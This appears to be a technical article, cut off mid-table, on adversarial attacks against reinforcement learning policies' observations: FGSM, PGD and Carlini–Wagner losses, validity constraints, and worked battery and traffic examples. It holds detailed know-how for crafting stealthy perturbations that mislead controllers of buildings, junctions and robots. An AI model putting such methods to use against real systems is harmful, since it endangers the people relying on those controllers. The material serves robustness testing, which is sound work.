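# Adversarial perturbation of constrained observations in reinforcement learning

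## Observations, perturbations and the rules an observation must obey

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total reward. Training produces a policy, a function that takes a description of the current situation and returns an action or a probability for each action. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. Researchers have trained such policies to play video games, switch traffic lights, and charge and discharge batteries in buildings.

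Small changes to a neural network's input can have large effects on its output. For example, an attacker can make an image classifier mistake one object for another by computing a change to the image that a person can't see. Policies share this weakness, so an attacker can change what a policy does by altering its observations, without changing the policy or its environment. Researchers run such attacks to test how robust a policy is. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts them among the most extensively studied attacks in the field.

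Much of that work assumed the input was an image. Many controllers instead receive a list of measurements that must obey rules. For example, a vehicle count is a whole number, and a house draws from the grid the power it needs beyond what its solar panels supply. An altered input that breaks such a rule can reveal the attack, and a robustness test that allows such inputs may report failures that no believable input could cause.

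Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied an attack on image classifiers to trained policies. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) credits them with the first attack of this type. Their policies played four Atari games and received the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels with values from 0 to 1. The attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes how a loss changes with each pixel and then moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. The loss is low when the policy puts all its weight on the action it already ranks highest, so raising the loss pushes the policy towards another action. In many cases, a change of 0.001 per pixel cut the score by half or more.

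That was a white-box attack, meaning the attacker had the policy's parameters and gradients. Huang and colleagues also tried black-box attacks, in which the attacker lacks both and takes the gradients from a surrogate, here a separately trained policy for the same game. These attacks did less damage but still lowered scores significantly in most games.

### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

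The policy under attack, called the victim policy, has finished training, and its parameters stay fixed. The state s is the true condition of the environment, and the observation o is the vector or image that reaches the victim policy. In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026), the state is the detailed traffic at a simulated road junction, and the observation is the queue length and the first vehicle's waiting time for each of eight lanes, 16 numbers in total. The perturbation δ is the altered observation minus the true one, so the victim policy receives o + δ.

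The usual model of an agent in its environment is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) for reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) adds an adversary ν, a function that replaces the state s with another state ν(s) before the agent observes it, and a perturbation set B(s), which contains the states the adversary may substitute for s. The result is the state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP, written (S, A, B, R, p, γ). This notation treats states and observations as the same; where the two differ, B(s) is a set of altered observations.

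At each step the adversary picks ν(s) from B(s), the victim policy π draws an action from π(a | ν(s)), and the environment transitions from the true state s. In traffic control, for example, a false report of a queue doesn't change the number of cars on the road, so Saleh and colleagues compute rewards and waiting times from the true traffic. *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (2024) makes the same point about the model in general, noting that the perturbation changes only what the policy observes and affects the environment only through the action.

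The equation that Zhang and colleagues derive for the strongest adversary shows this directly. For a fixed policy, the expected discounted reward from state s under the worst perturbations satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

Only the policy π receives the altered state ŝ, while the transition and the reward still depend on the true state s. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states, in which the adversary reports the first state as the second, and the second and third as the first. The policy that is optimal without an adversary then earns no reward, while a policy that acts at random does as well as before because it ignores the observation.

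Two older models resemble adversarial perturbation of observations but do not capture it. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent also cannot see the true state, but its observations come from fixed probabilities, whereas an adversary picks whichever observation is worst for the policy. In a robust Markov decision process, the adversary changes the transition probabilities and the agent sees the true state, which suits uncertainty about a robot's mass better than a false sensor reading.

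The dependence on the true state also distinguishes attacks on policies from attacks on classifiers. While a misled classifier makes one wrong prediction, a misled policy takes an action that leads to a different true state, and the next perturbation starts from there. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* how perturbations compound along a trajectory in this way, so that an attack of fixed strength can be too weak at some points and ruinous at others.

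### Norm balls and valid observations

The definition of an SA-MDP leaves B(s) open. Zhang and colleagues describe it as usually a task-specific set of neighbouring states, close enough for the observation to stay meaningful. In their experiments they used an ℓ∞ ball, the set of all vectors in which no feature differs from its true value by more than a budget ε. A ball can also be defined with the ℓ2 norm, which measures ordinary distance, or the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. Most work on policies limits the adversary to a ball of some kind, but even a small ball can allow serious harm. With a budget of one grey level in 255, Zhang and colleagues reduced a standard Pong agent's score from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst.

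A ball limits only the distance between the altered observation and the true one. Validity constraints, which are rules that every real observation obeys, can also define B(s) by requiring the altered observation to obey them too. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025), which deals with classifiers, writes these rules as inequalities gⱼ(x) ≤ bⱼ on the feature vector x. Its attack is the smallest perturbation δ in the ℓ2 norm that changes the classifier's label while x + δ satisfies every inequality. An equation can be written as two opposite inequalities. For a policy attacked with budget ε, the corresponding perturbation set contains every o + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and gⱼ(o + δ) ≤ bⱼ for all j.

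This set lies inside the ball, and shrinking the set cannot lower the minimum in the equation for V(s). The strongest attack that obeys the rules therefore does at most as much damage as the strongest attack that ignores them. The size of any difference has to be measured.

Researchers working with images could mostly ignore the rules an observation must obey. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) remark in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, a paper on classifiers, that images generally remain valid after slight changes to their pixels. This is true if any grid of pixels between black and white counts as a valid image, but pixels in an ordinary 8-bit image must be whole numbers from 0 to 255. The change of 0.001 that halved scores for Huang and colleagues disappears on conversion to that format, as they note, so an attacker who had to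 deliver an 8-bit image could not have used it.

A stricter definition of "valid" removes most of this convenience. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, call a state valid only if some policy can reach it from the start of the task. Pixel noise often fails this test, since no game or simulator would draw the noisy frame. In a driving simulator, they found that noise with a budget of 15 grey levels was plainly visible but left the pedestrians in place. One of the attacks by Huang and colleagues, with an ℓ1 budget, painted a second ball on the Pong screen. Sun and colleagues concede that nobody can check strict validity from limited data, so they settle for "realistic" states, which lie within a set distance of a valid one. They use this rule to replace the norm budget around the true state, rather than to narrow it,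 so their attack can remove the pedestrians.

Invalid perturbations are easier to detect in structured observations, because a few lines of code can check the rules. Simonetto and colleagues ran projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small FGSM steps and returns to the ball after each, against a neural network that distinguishes botnet traffic from ordinary network traffic. The attack fooled the classifier on all 389 test examples, but none of the altered examples obeyed the rules of the data. Against a second classifier, which judges loan applications, the attack succeeded on 22.2% of the examples, and again none of the altered examples were valid.

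These results come from classifiers, but the same arithmetic applies to a policy that takes a vector as input. Suppose one reading must equal the difference of two others. FGSM moves each of the three up or down by exactly ε, and three changes of equal size never cancel, so a single full step always violates this constraint.

### Kinds of validity constraint

| Kind of rule | General form | Example |
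|---|---|---|
| Range | lower limit ≤ oᵢ ≤ upper limit | Solar irradiance is never negative |
| Fixed feature | oᵢ keeps its true value | The hour, which the controller reads from its own clock |
| Whole number | oᵢ is one of 0, 1, 2, … | Vehicles waiting in a lane |
| One-hot code | every entry is 0 or 1, and exactly one is 1 | Which of eight signal phases is on |
| Linear balance | a weighted sum of features equals a constant | Net demand equals load minus solar generation |
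| Inequality between features | oᵢ ≤ oⱼ | A host name is no longer than the web address that contains it |
| Nonlinear law | h(o) = 0 with h nonlinear | In a direct-current circuit, power equals voltage times current |
| If-then rule | if condition A holds, so does B | If it is night, solar generation is zero |
| Consistency over time | oₜ is possible after the observations before it | Outdoor temperature changes only so much between two readings |

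Simonetto and colleagues build most of these kinds of rule from a small formal language. It consists of features, constants, the original value of a feature, the four arithmetic operations, comparisons, membership of a finite list, and the words "and" and "or". A fixed feature must equal its original value. An if-then rule is rewritten with "or", so "if it is night, solar generation is zero" becomes "it is day or solar generation is zero". Their loan data have 94 range limits, 19 fixed features and 10 relations between features, 7 of them nonlinear. One of the nonlinear relations gives the monthly instalment as a function of the amount, the interest rate and the term, so changing any one of these four numbers alone makes the application invalid.

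Earlier attacks on classifiers each handled only some kinds of rule. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) lists one that leaves fixed features unchanged, one that keeps a feature inside a range set by another feature, and one that learns Boolean rules from data. Most of them are modified image attacks. The language of Simonetto and colleagues covers more kinds of rule, but it describes one example at a time and cannot refer to the previous one. A policy receives a sequence of observations, so which observations are feasible can depend on earlier ones.

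In *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024) attacked agents that control a battery in CityLearn, a simulator that uses recorded data from residential buildings. Each observation has 31 features, including the building's load, solar generation and net consumption. In the version of the attack tuned for stealth, they kept every feature between 0 and 1, because a negative value for irradiance or generation would make the attack obvious. They left solar generation and the time features unchanged. Net consumption could change by up to 0.00048, because it has a different scale, and every other feature by up to 0.03.

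Each of these limits applies to one feature by itself. Together they form a box, so an observation can satisfy all of them and still have a net consumption that is inconsistent with its load and generation.

### What the attacker can change, and what the agent may do

Validity constraints hold for every real observation, whoever the attacker is, while access constraints limit which features a particular attacker can change and in which direction. For example, the attacker that Saleh and colleagues study can influence reports from only one of the four roads into a junction. She can invent vehicles on that road but cannot erase real ones. So δ is zero in 14 of the 16 entries and cannot be negative in the other two, which are the queue lengths of that road's two lanes. The largest budget they test allows 20 invented vehicles per lane.

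An access constraint restricts the perturbation δ, while a validity constraint restricts the perturbed observation o + δ. Meeting one does little to ensure that the other is met. Saleh and colleagues leave waiting times unperturbed, which they call the conservative choice. An empty lane can therefore acquire a queue of 20 vehicles in which the first has waited zero seconds. This perturbation satisfies the access constraint, but the resulting observation is implausible.

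A feature can be fixed by either an access constraint or a validity constraint. Broda-Milian and colleagues mention an attacker who can change sensor readings but not the controller's internal time, which is an access constraint. If the attacker could rewrite the time in the observation, a controller that compared it with its own clock would still catch the change, so the feature would be fixed by a validity constraint. Both constraints require δᵢ = 0, but better access removes only the first. The feasible set contains the altered observations that meet the budget, the validity constraints and the access constraints.

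Constrained reinforcement learning has a similar name but is a different subject, in which the limits apply to the agent's behaviour. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, use its standard model, the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost alongside the reward and requires the expected total cost to stay below a threshold. For instance, a car should reach its goal quickly and hit nothing on the way. In that literature, "feasible" describes a policy that stays below the threshold, not an observation.

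Liu and colleagues attack observations and limit the perturbation only by a norm ball. One of their attacks looks for the altered observation that leads to the highest reward. It works because a policy that earns more than the best safe policy must break the cost limit. Such a violation does not show whether the observation was valid, since a valid observation could cause one and an invalid observation might not.

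### The battery example

For example, an invented battery controller receives the load L of a house, the solar generation G, and the net demand N, which is what the house still needs from the grid. An observation is valid if N = L − G and each value is between 0 and 1. Since N cannot be negative, generation never exceeds load, and this house never sells power. The true observation is L = 0.6, G = 0.5 and N = 0.1.

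The controller gives each possible action a score and takes the action with the highest. The margin is the score of the action it prefers minus the score of the best rival, and the action changes when the margin falls below zero. For charging the battery the margin is

m = 2G − L − N − 0.1,

and the controller charges when m is positive. At the true observation m = 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.2, so it charges. An attack succeeds if it finds a point of the feasible set at which m is negative. The third input adds no information, since L and G already determine N, but the controller gives it a weight of its own, so an attacker who ignores the balance can push on N separately.

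## The Carlini–Wagner attack on a policy and the losses it needs

The battery controller stops charging when its margin falls below zero. To test how easily a perturbed observation can cause this, an evaluator needs to find a small perturbation that pushes the margin below zero. FGSM does this poorly because it takes a single step of fixed length, which may stop short of the point where the action changes or go well past it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) gives a procedure that searches for the smallest perturbation that works.

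Carlini and Wagner developed the attack on image classifiers. Some of these classifiers used defensive distillation, a training method that had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The new attack fooled them on every test image. It needs only a network that scores each option, and within a year other researchers had applied it to policies.

### The attack step by step

Carlini and Wagner start with an image x and a target label t that they want the classifier to assign to it. They look for the smallest perturbation δ such that the classifier labels x + δ as t and every pixel of x + δ stays between 0 and 1. Gradient descent cannot enforce the label condition directly, because labels change in jumps and have no useful gradient. They therefore replace the condition with a function f that is zero or negative exactly when the classifier assigns the label t.

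For a policy, let z(o, a) be the score of action a at observation o, and let a* be the action the policy prefers at the true observation. If any other action counts as a success, the function is

f(o′) = max( z(o′, a*) − max over a ≠ a* of z(o′, a), −κ ).

The difference inside the outer brackets is the margin. An attacker who wants one particular action t replaces it with the best score among the other actions minus the score of t, which is the form Carlini and Wagner used. The attack then minimises

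‖δ‖₂² + c · f(o + δ),

where the positive number c sets the weight of the margin relative to the size of the perturbation.

The confidence parameter κ sets how far the margin must fall. With κ = 0, f becomes flat as soon as a rival action leads, and the norm term pulls the perturbation back to the point where the two actions tie. With κ = 1, f keeps falling until the rival leads by 1. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 to measure robustness and high-confidence examples to fool a second classifier that they had not attacked directly. A larger lead also helps the attack survive small later changes to the observation, such as rounding.

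The features must also stay in range. For a range from 0 to 1, Carlini and Wagner write each feature as

o′ᵢ = ½ (tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

and let the optimiser vary wᵢ. The tanh function turns any real number into a value between −1 and 1, so o′ᵢ lies between 0 and 1 whatever wᵢ is. For a feature with limits l and u, the formula becomes l + ½(u − l)(tanh(wᵢ) + 1).

For one observation, the whole procedure runs as follows:

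1. Record the preferred action a* and pick a starting value for c.
2. Set w so that o′ equals the true observation o.
3. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to w and take a step with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable. Repeat this for a fixed number of steps.
4. Keep the smallest perturbation so far that changes the action.
5. Lower c if the run succeeded, raise it if the run failed, and return to step 2.

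The attack needs a search over c. If c is too small, the norm term dominates and the action never changes. If c is too large, the first steps go wherever f falls fastest, regardless of distance, and the search ends with a larger perturbation than necessary. On images of handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations grew. Carlini and Wagner recommend the smallest c that works. In 70% of cases, this gave a perturbation within 5% of the best they found with any c.

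Carlini and Wagner also compared tanh with two other ways of keeping pixels in range. One clips the pixels after every step, which can disrupt optimisers that carry momentum from earlier steps. The other clips them inside the loss, where a pixel far beyond its limit has a gradient of zero, so the optimiser has no gradient to bring it back into range. For randomly chosen target labels, the average ℓ2 distance was 3.47 with tanh, 3.41 with clipping after each step and 4.11 with clipping inside the loss. On this evidence, tanh is mainly a convenience rather than an improvement over clipping after each step.

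It also has a weakness at the limits, because the derivative of o′ᵢ with respect to wᵢ is 2o′ᵢ(1 − o′ᵢ), which vanishes at 0 and 1. A feature that starts at exactly 0, such as the queue in an empty lane, has no finite wᵢ. Carlini and Wagner stretch the scale slightly to avoid this problem.

Other norms need changes to the objective. The ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest change, so its gradient shrinks that change and ignores others that are nearly as large. One of those can become the largest at the next step, which makes the search oscillate. Carlini and Wagner replace this norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ, and they reduce τ by a tenth whenever all changes fit below it. To minimise the number of altered pixels, they repeat the ℓ2 attack until it fails, and after each successful run they freeze the pixel whose change did least to lower f. The same approach would suit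 an attacker who can alter only a few sensors.

### The battery example without the balance rule

The battery controller's margin is m = 2G − L − N − 0.1, which equals 0.2 at the true observation L = 0.6, G = 0.5, N = 0.1. If the attacker ignores the rule N = L − G, a perturbation changes the margin by 2δ_G − δ_L − δ_N. The gradient of m with respect to (L, G, N) is (−1, 2, −1), so the most efficient perturbation points in the opposite direction, along (1, −2, 1).

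A step of length t along (1, −2, 1), meaning δ = t(1, −2, 1), lowers the margin by 6t. The margin reaches zero at t = 0.2/6 = 0.033. The smallest flip is therefore

δ = (0.033, −0.067, 0.033), with ‖δ‖₂ = 0.082,

and any slightly longer step in the same direction makes the controller stop charging.

In this example, as long as the margin is positive, the objective has its minimum at δ = (c/2)(1, −2, 1), where the margin is 0.2 − 3c. With c = 0.05 the margin is still 0.05, so the controller charges and the attack fails. From c = 0.067 upwards, the minimum lies where the margin is zero, so the search over c settles near 0.067. With κ = 0.1 the margin would have to reach −0.1, and the norm of δ would rise to 0.122.

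The altered observation has load L = 0.633, generation G = 0.433 and net demand N = 0.133. Net demand should equal L − G, which is now 0.200, so a single subtraction is enough to detect the attack. The tanh function keeps every feature in range, but the objective has no term for the balance N = L − G. Because the objective is a sum, an attacker can add a penalty for breaking this balance.

Small perturbations can also move images out of the set of plausible inputs. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on image classifiers, measured the distance from the altered images to the manifold (the surface on which the real images lie), and found that the altered images had left it.

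### Projected gradient descent

PGD starts from the opposite end. The attacker fixes a budget ε and looks for the perturbation within it that raises a loss as far as possible. With the ℓ∞ norm, each step is

δ ← clip( δ + η · sign(∇L(o + δ)), −ε, ε ),

where L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient and η is the step size. The clipping is the projection, since it moves δ to the nearest point of the ball. Broda-Milian and colleagues took 100 such steps for each observation of their battery agents, starting with η = 0.01 and halving it at regular intervals.

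In the battery example, PGD with −m as its loss raises L and N by ε and lowers G by ε, so the margin falls to 0.2 − 4ε. A budget of 0.04 leaves the margin at 0.04, so the attack fails. A budget of 0.08 lowers it to −0.12, well past the point where the action changes, because PGD uses the whole budget even when a smaller perturbation would suffice.

*The ART of CityLearn* (Broda-Milian, 2024) classifies attacks like Carlini–Wagner as minimum-norm and attacks like PGD as maximum-confidence. A minimum-norm attack can change the action even when the observation is far from the decision boundary, the surface where the preferred action changes, but the perturbation may exceed the attacker's budget ε. A maximum-confidence attack always stays within the budget but may fail to change the action. PGD therefore fits the state-adversarial Markov decision process with a norm ball more directly. An evaluator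 can still use a minimum-norm attack there by discarding every perturbation larger than ε, and the perturbation sizes also measure how robust the policy is at each step.

The Carlini–Wagner attack takes much longer. In their comparison of losses, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c for each image and took 10,000 steps for each value, or 200,000 gradient computations per image. They add that 1,000 steps usually come close to the final result. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the extra computation gained little. An iterative sign attack much like PGD also succeeded on every digit, and its largest change to any pixel averaged 0.19, against 0.16 for theirs. A single FGSM step succeeded on 42% of digits. For policies, *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) lists a Carlini–Wagner version of the attack by Huang and colleagues as too slow to run in real time,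 while FGSM is fast enough. This limits an attacker more than an evaluator, who can pause a simulator between steps.

### Action scores in value networks and policies

A classifier's last layer produces raw scores, called logits, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f, some computed from logits and some from probabilities. With random target labels, the hinge on logits (the function f above with κ = 0) succeeded on every digit, while the same hinge on probabilities succeeded on 44%. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, always succeeded but needed perturbations about a quarter larger.

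Carlini and Wagner explain this by the shape of the softmax. Near the original image, the target's probability hardly changes when the image changes slightly, so c must be very large before the optimiser moves. Closer to the decision boundary, the gradient is about a million times larger, and the same c makes the loss term far outweigh the distance term. Defensive distillation had protected classifiers in a related way, by making the logits so large that the probabilities rounded to exactly 0 or 1 and the gradient to exactly 0, though the logits themselves still had useful gradients. The same problem can arise with a policy that gives one action a probability close to 1.

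A discrete policy network also outputs one logit per action, and the attacker can use them directly in f. If only the probabilities are available, the attacker can use their logarithms, because the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the corresponding logits.

A value network, such as a deep Q-network (DQN), outputs a value Q(o, a) for each action instead of a probability. This value estimates the total discounted reward that follows, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. The attack uses these values in place of the class scores. Their scale depends on the rewards, so multiplying every reward by 100 also multiplies the margin by 100, and the attacker has to adjust c and κ.

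Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used the attack on agents that played five Atari games. Some agents were DQNs, and others had learned a policy directly with A3C. At each attacked step, the target was the action the agent ranked lowest. The attack is designed to find the smallest perturbation, but Lin and colleagues stopped it as soon as the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any pixel, fell below 0.007, which is less than two grey levels out of 255.

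They also used the scores to decide when to attack. They attacked an observation only when the highest action probability exceeded the lowest by a large margin. For DQNs, they first converted the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax. In Pong, the margin is large when the ball is close to the paddle. On average, attacking a quarter of the steps reduced the reward as much as attacking all of them.

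### Why the loss must be differentiable

Gradient descent works only if a slight change to a feature produces a slight change in the loss. A loss based on the chosen action doesn't meet this condition, because a policy that picks the highest-scoring action usually picks the same one after a tiny perturbation. The derivative is then zero, and at the decision boundary, where the action jumps, no derivative exists. For example, a loss that equals 1 while the battery charges and 0 otherwise is constant near the true observation. The margin between the action scores changes with every feature, so gradient descent can use it.

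Total reward is even harder to differentiate, because the perturbation affects later rewards only through the environment. The attacker would therefore need the derivative of the environment. Most simulators don't provide one, and a real road junction has no equations to differentiate.

An attacker without the victim policy's gradients can estimate them if the policy returns scores for chosen inputs. Xiao and colleagues use finite differences. They compute the loss with one feature raised slightly and again with it lowered by the same amount from its original value, then divide the difference by the distance between the two inputs. This takes two queries per feature, so a single gradient takes 56,448 queries for an Atari agent that sees four screens of 84 by 84 pixels, but only 62 for a CityLearn agent with 31 features. Where the loss is flat, the estimated gradient is still zero, because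 both inputs produce the same action.

The loss must therefore be a differentiable substitute for what the attacker wants, and the two can conflict. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a small grid where one exit gives a reward of 1 and another gives −1. The best and worst routes both turn right at the same square, so the agent loses most if the attacker leaves it alone there. An attack that always pushes the agent away from its preferred action makes it less likely to turn right, and so keeps it from reaching the worst exit.

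To address this, they train a second policy, which they call deceptive, to collect as little reward as possible in the same environment. At each step, they look for a perturbation that makes the victim policy behave like the deceptive one. Their loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is differentiable for ordinary policy networks. The deceptive policy takes account of the environment during its training, so the attack never has to differentiate the environment. In most of their Atari games and simulated robot tasks, this attack left the victim with less reward than the other attacks they tried.

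### Distances between actions, critics and learned models

Many policies output numbers such as a steering angle, so there are no separate actions to score. The usual loss is then the squared difference between the action at the altered observation and the action at the true one. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, point out that many such policies draw their action from a distribution, and that an attack based on one random draw ignores the rest of it. They compare the whole distributions instead, using the Bhattacharyya distance

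−ln ∫ √( π(a | o + δ) · π(a | o) ) da,

which is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they overlap less. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance d apart, it equals d²/(8σ²). A shift in the mean action therefore counts for more when the policy varies little.

Any distance of this kind is smallest at δ = 0, where its gradient is zero, so the search must start from a slightly different point. Duan and colleagues add a little random noise first. They tested PGD with this loss on three simulated driving tasks with a budget of 0.1. On average, it reduced the reward by 18.67% more than the best competing attack. Most of that average comes from one task, where the reduction was 45% larger. On the other two, it was 5% and 6% larger.

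A large change in action may still do little harm, so an attacker can use a critic to target future reward more directly. Many training methods produce a critic alongside the policy, as a network that estimates the future reward Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. The attacker can look for the perturbation δ that minimises Q(s, π(o + δ)), following the gradient back through the critic to the action and through the policy to the observation. The critic should still receive the true state.

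Xiao and colleagues instead use values to train a network that produces the perturbations. The network learns much as a policy does, but with the sign of the reward reversed. Its output passes through ε · tanh, which keeps every perturbation within the budget. After training, computing a perturbation takes one pass through the network, which is fast enough for real time.

#### The demonstration-guided attack

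A critic belongs to the victim policy, and an attacker may not have it. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, built a loss from recordings alone. Their victims came from constrained reinforcement learning, with a safety cost for faults such as crossing a boundary. For each victim, the attacker has 20 recorded episodes of normal behaviour and an environment with the same task, and trains three networks:

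- A dynamics model F predicts the next observation from the current observation and an action.
- A surrogate policy π̂ learns the task in the attacker's own environment.
- A score Ĉ learns to output −1 for states from the recordings and +1 for states that the surrogate visits while it is still learning.

The attack runs 25 steps of PGD on

Ĉ( F(oₜ, π̂(oₜ + δ)) ).

All three networks are differentiable, so the gradient of the predicted cost with respect to δ can be computed. The dynamics model, like a critic, receives the true observation oₜ. Fan and colleagues call Ĉ a constraint because it represents the safety limit. Ĉ does not check whether an observation is valid, and the attack is limited only by a norm budget and the range of each feature.

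The score is trained only to distinguish careful behaviour from the surrogate's, without any real safety violations, so it might have contributed nothing. To test this, Fan and colleagues shuffled the labels −1 and +1, retrained the score, and repeated this three times. The scrambled scores had the same architecture and training but no information about which states were safe. This test was white-box, because they took gradients through the victim policy. The table gives the average safety cost per episode with a budget of 0.1. Its last row comes from their separate black-box runs, with gradients through the surrogate.

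| Attack | CarCircle | CarRun | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random noise | 39.1 | 34.0 | 11.7 | 128.8 |
| Scrambled score, victim's gradients | 52.8 | 49.8 | 14.9 | 83.9 |
| Learned score, victim's gradients | 100.7 | 70.2 | 68.8 | 267.1 |
| Learned score, surrogate's gradients | 96.8 | 58.5 | 43.2 | 65.6 |

The learned score did more damage than the scrambled ones on every task, so it does point towards unsafe states. The scrambled scores still beat random noise on three of the four tasks, so part of the damage comes from pushing the policy hard in any consistent direction. On DroneRun, the learned score caused a cost of 267.1 with the victim's gradients but only 65.6 with the surrogate's, which is less than random noise caused. The loss worked with the victim's gradients, so the surrogate was probably too unlike the victim.

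Fan and colleagues also tried the attack on a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. They altered the features that a neural network had extracted from the camera image, together with the measured speed and turning rate. Using the surrogate's gradients, the attack drove the robot off the track in 17 of 19 runs. Attacks that used the same surrogate but only maximised the change in the policy's output did so in 10 of 25. When the attacker had the victim's own gradients, attacks using the learned score and attacks using an action-distance loss each succeeded in all five runs. The samples are small, but they suggest that the choice of loss matters most when the gradients are inexact. An attack that used the victim's own cost critic succeeded in only 3 of 10 runs, because the critic's estimate barely changed within the perturbation budget.

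An attacker can also plan with a learned model without using the model's gradient. Lin and colleagues trained a network to predict future Atari screens, sampled 2,000 possible action sequences, and refined those predicted to end closest to a target screen. They then used the Carlini–Wagner attack to make the agent take the first action of the best sequence, and planned again from the next screen. When the target was fewer than 40 steps ahead, the agent ended up close to it more than 70% of the time in three of the five games.

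### Continuous actions and the bifurcation layer

Changing an agent's actions can have little effect on its performance. Broda-Milian and colleagues attacked an agent that controlled a battery by choosing among 20 levels of charging and discharging. Two attacks for which any change of action counted as success altered about 99% of its choices. Electricity consumption, measured relative to a building without a learned controller, rose only from 0.88 to 0.91 under one attack and 0.93 under the other. The agent usually moved to a neighbouring level, charging slightly more or less than it would have without the attack.

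Broda-Milian and colleagues then trained an adversarial policy to choose the worst action at each step and forced the agent to take it. Consumption rose to 3.27, but the perturbations were about ten times larger and changed temperature readings by several degrees at every step.

The grouped loss is a compromise between these two attacks. It accepts any action from a group G that would do real harm. If the agent wants to charge, G contains all the discharging actions, and the attack tries to bring

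z(o′, a*) − max over a in G of z(o′, a)

below zero. The attack is then free to pick whichever discharging action is easiest to reach. Broda-Milian and colleagues implement this with a bifurcation layer, which they add to the attacker's copy of the network. It outputs only two scores, the highest among the charging actions and the highest among the discharging ones. Existing attack software can then treat the agent as a classifier with two classes.

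A continuous agent has one output y, which is positive for charging and negative for discharging. It has no scores, so there is no decision boundary to cross. The bifurcation layer turns y into a pair of scores, (y, −y). If y = 0.3, the scores are 0.3 and −0.3 and the margin is 0.6. The margin falls only if y falls, and it reaches zero where charging turns into discharging.

The squared difference between actions doesn't depend on the direction of the change. Starting from y = 0.3, it grows by the same amount whether the action moves to 0.6 or to 0. An attack on that loss may therefore make the agent charge more, while an attack on the pair always pushes it towards discharging.

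Broda-Milian and colleagues consider minimum-norm attacks unsuitable for continuous agents because a single output has no boundary to cross. The layer creates one, but a minimum-norm attack with κ = 0 would stop just beyond it, at a discharge too small to matter. A positive κ would require a discharge of at least κ/2. They used PGD, which keeps increasing the perturbation until it reaches the budget.

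They compared PGD with and without the layer at a budget of 0.05. The continuous agent was trained with soft actor-critic. The first three measures in the table are relative to a building without a learned controller, so lower is better for the building. Ramping measures how abruptly demand changes. A reversal is a step at which the agent charges when it would have discharged, or vice versa.

| Agent and attack | Electricity consumption | Daily peaks | Ramping | Reversals |
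|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous agent, PGD without the layer | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 27% |
| Continuous agent, PGD with the layer | 1.24 | 1.93 | 2.06 | 95.7% |
| Discrete agent, PGD without the layer | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.16 | 4.2% |
| Discrete agent, PGD with the layer | 0.96 | 1.14 | 1.52 | 26.1% |

With the layer, the attack reversed nearly every decision of the continuous agent, and the building used 24% more electricity than it would have without a learned controller. The attack affected the discrete agent much less. The two agents also differed in their learning algorithms, so Broda-Milian and colleagues trained another continuous agent with the discrete agent's algorithm. Discrete actions reduced the effect of the attack by about three quarters.

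This comparison used the same budget for every feature. Broda-Milian and colleagues found that this budget could change solar generation and net consumption by many times their own value. The stealthier version of the attack set separate limits for these two features, and the bifurcation layer still did more damage than the direct loss.

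## Turning constraints into differentiable penalties

An attacker can keep the features consistent with one another by adding a penalty to the loss for each validity constraint. The penalty is zero when the constraint holds and grows with the violation. Like the rest of the loss, it needs a gradient. Nearly all the experiments described below were attacks on classifiers rather than policies.

### Writing a rule as a function

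Simonetto and colleagues give a penalty for each construct of their constraint language. In the table, a and b are numbers that depend on the features, and P and Q are rules with penalties p and q.

| Rule | Penalty | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| a = b | abs(a − b) | Net demand is 0.133 but should be 0.200: penalty 0.067 |
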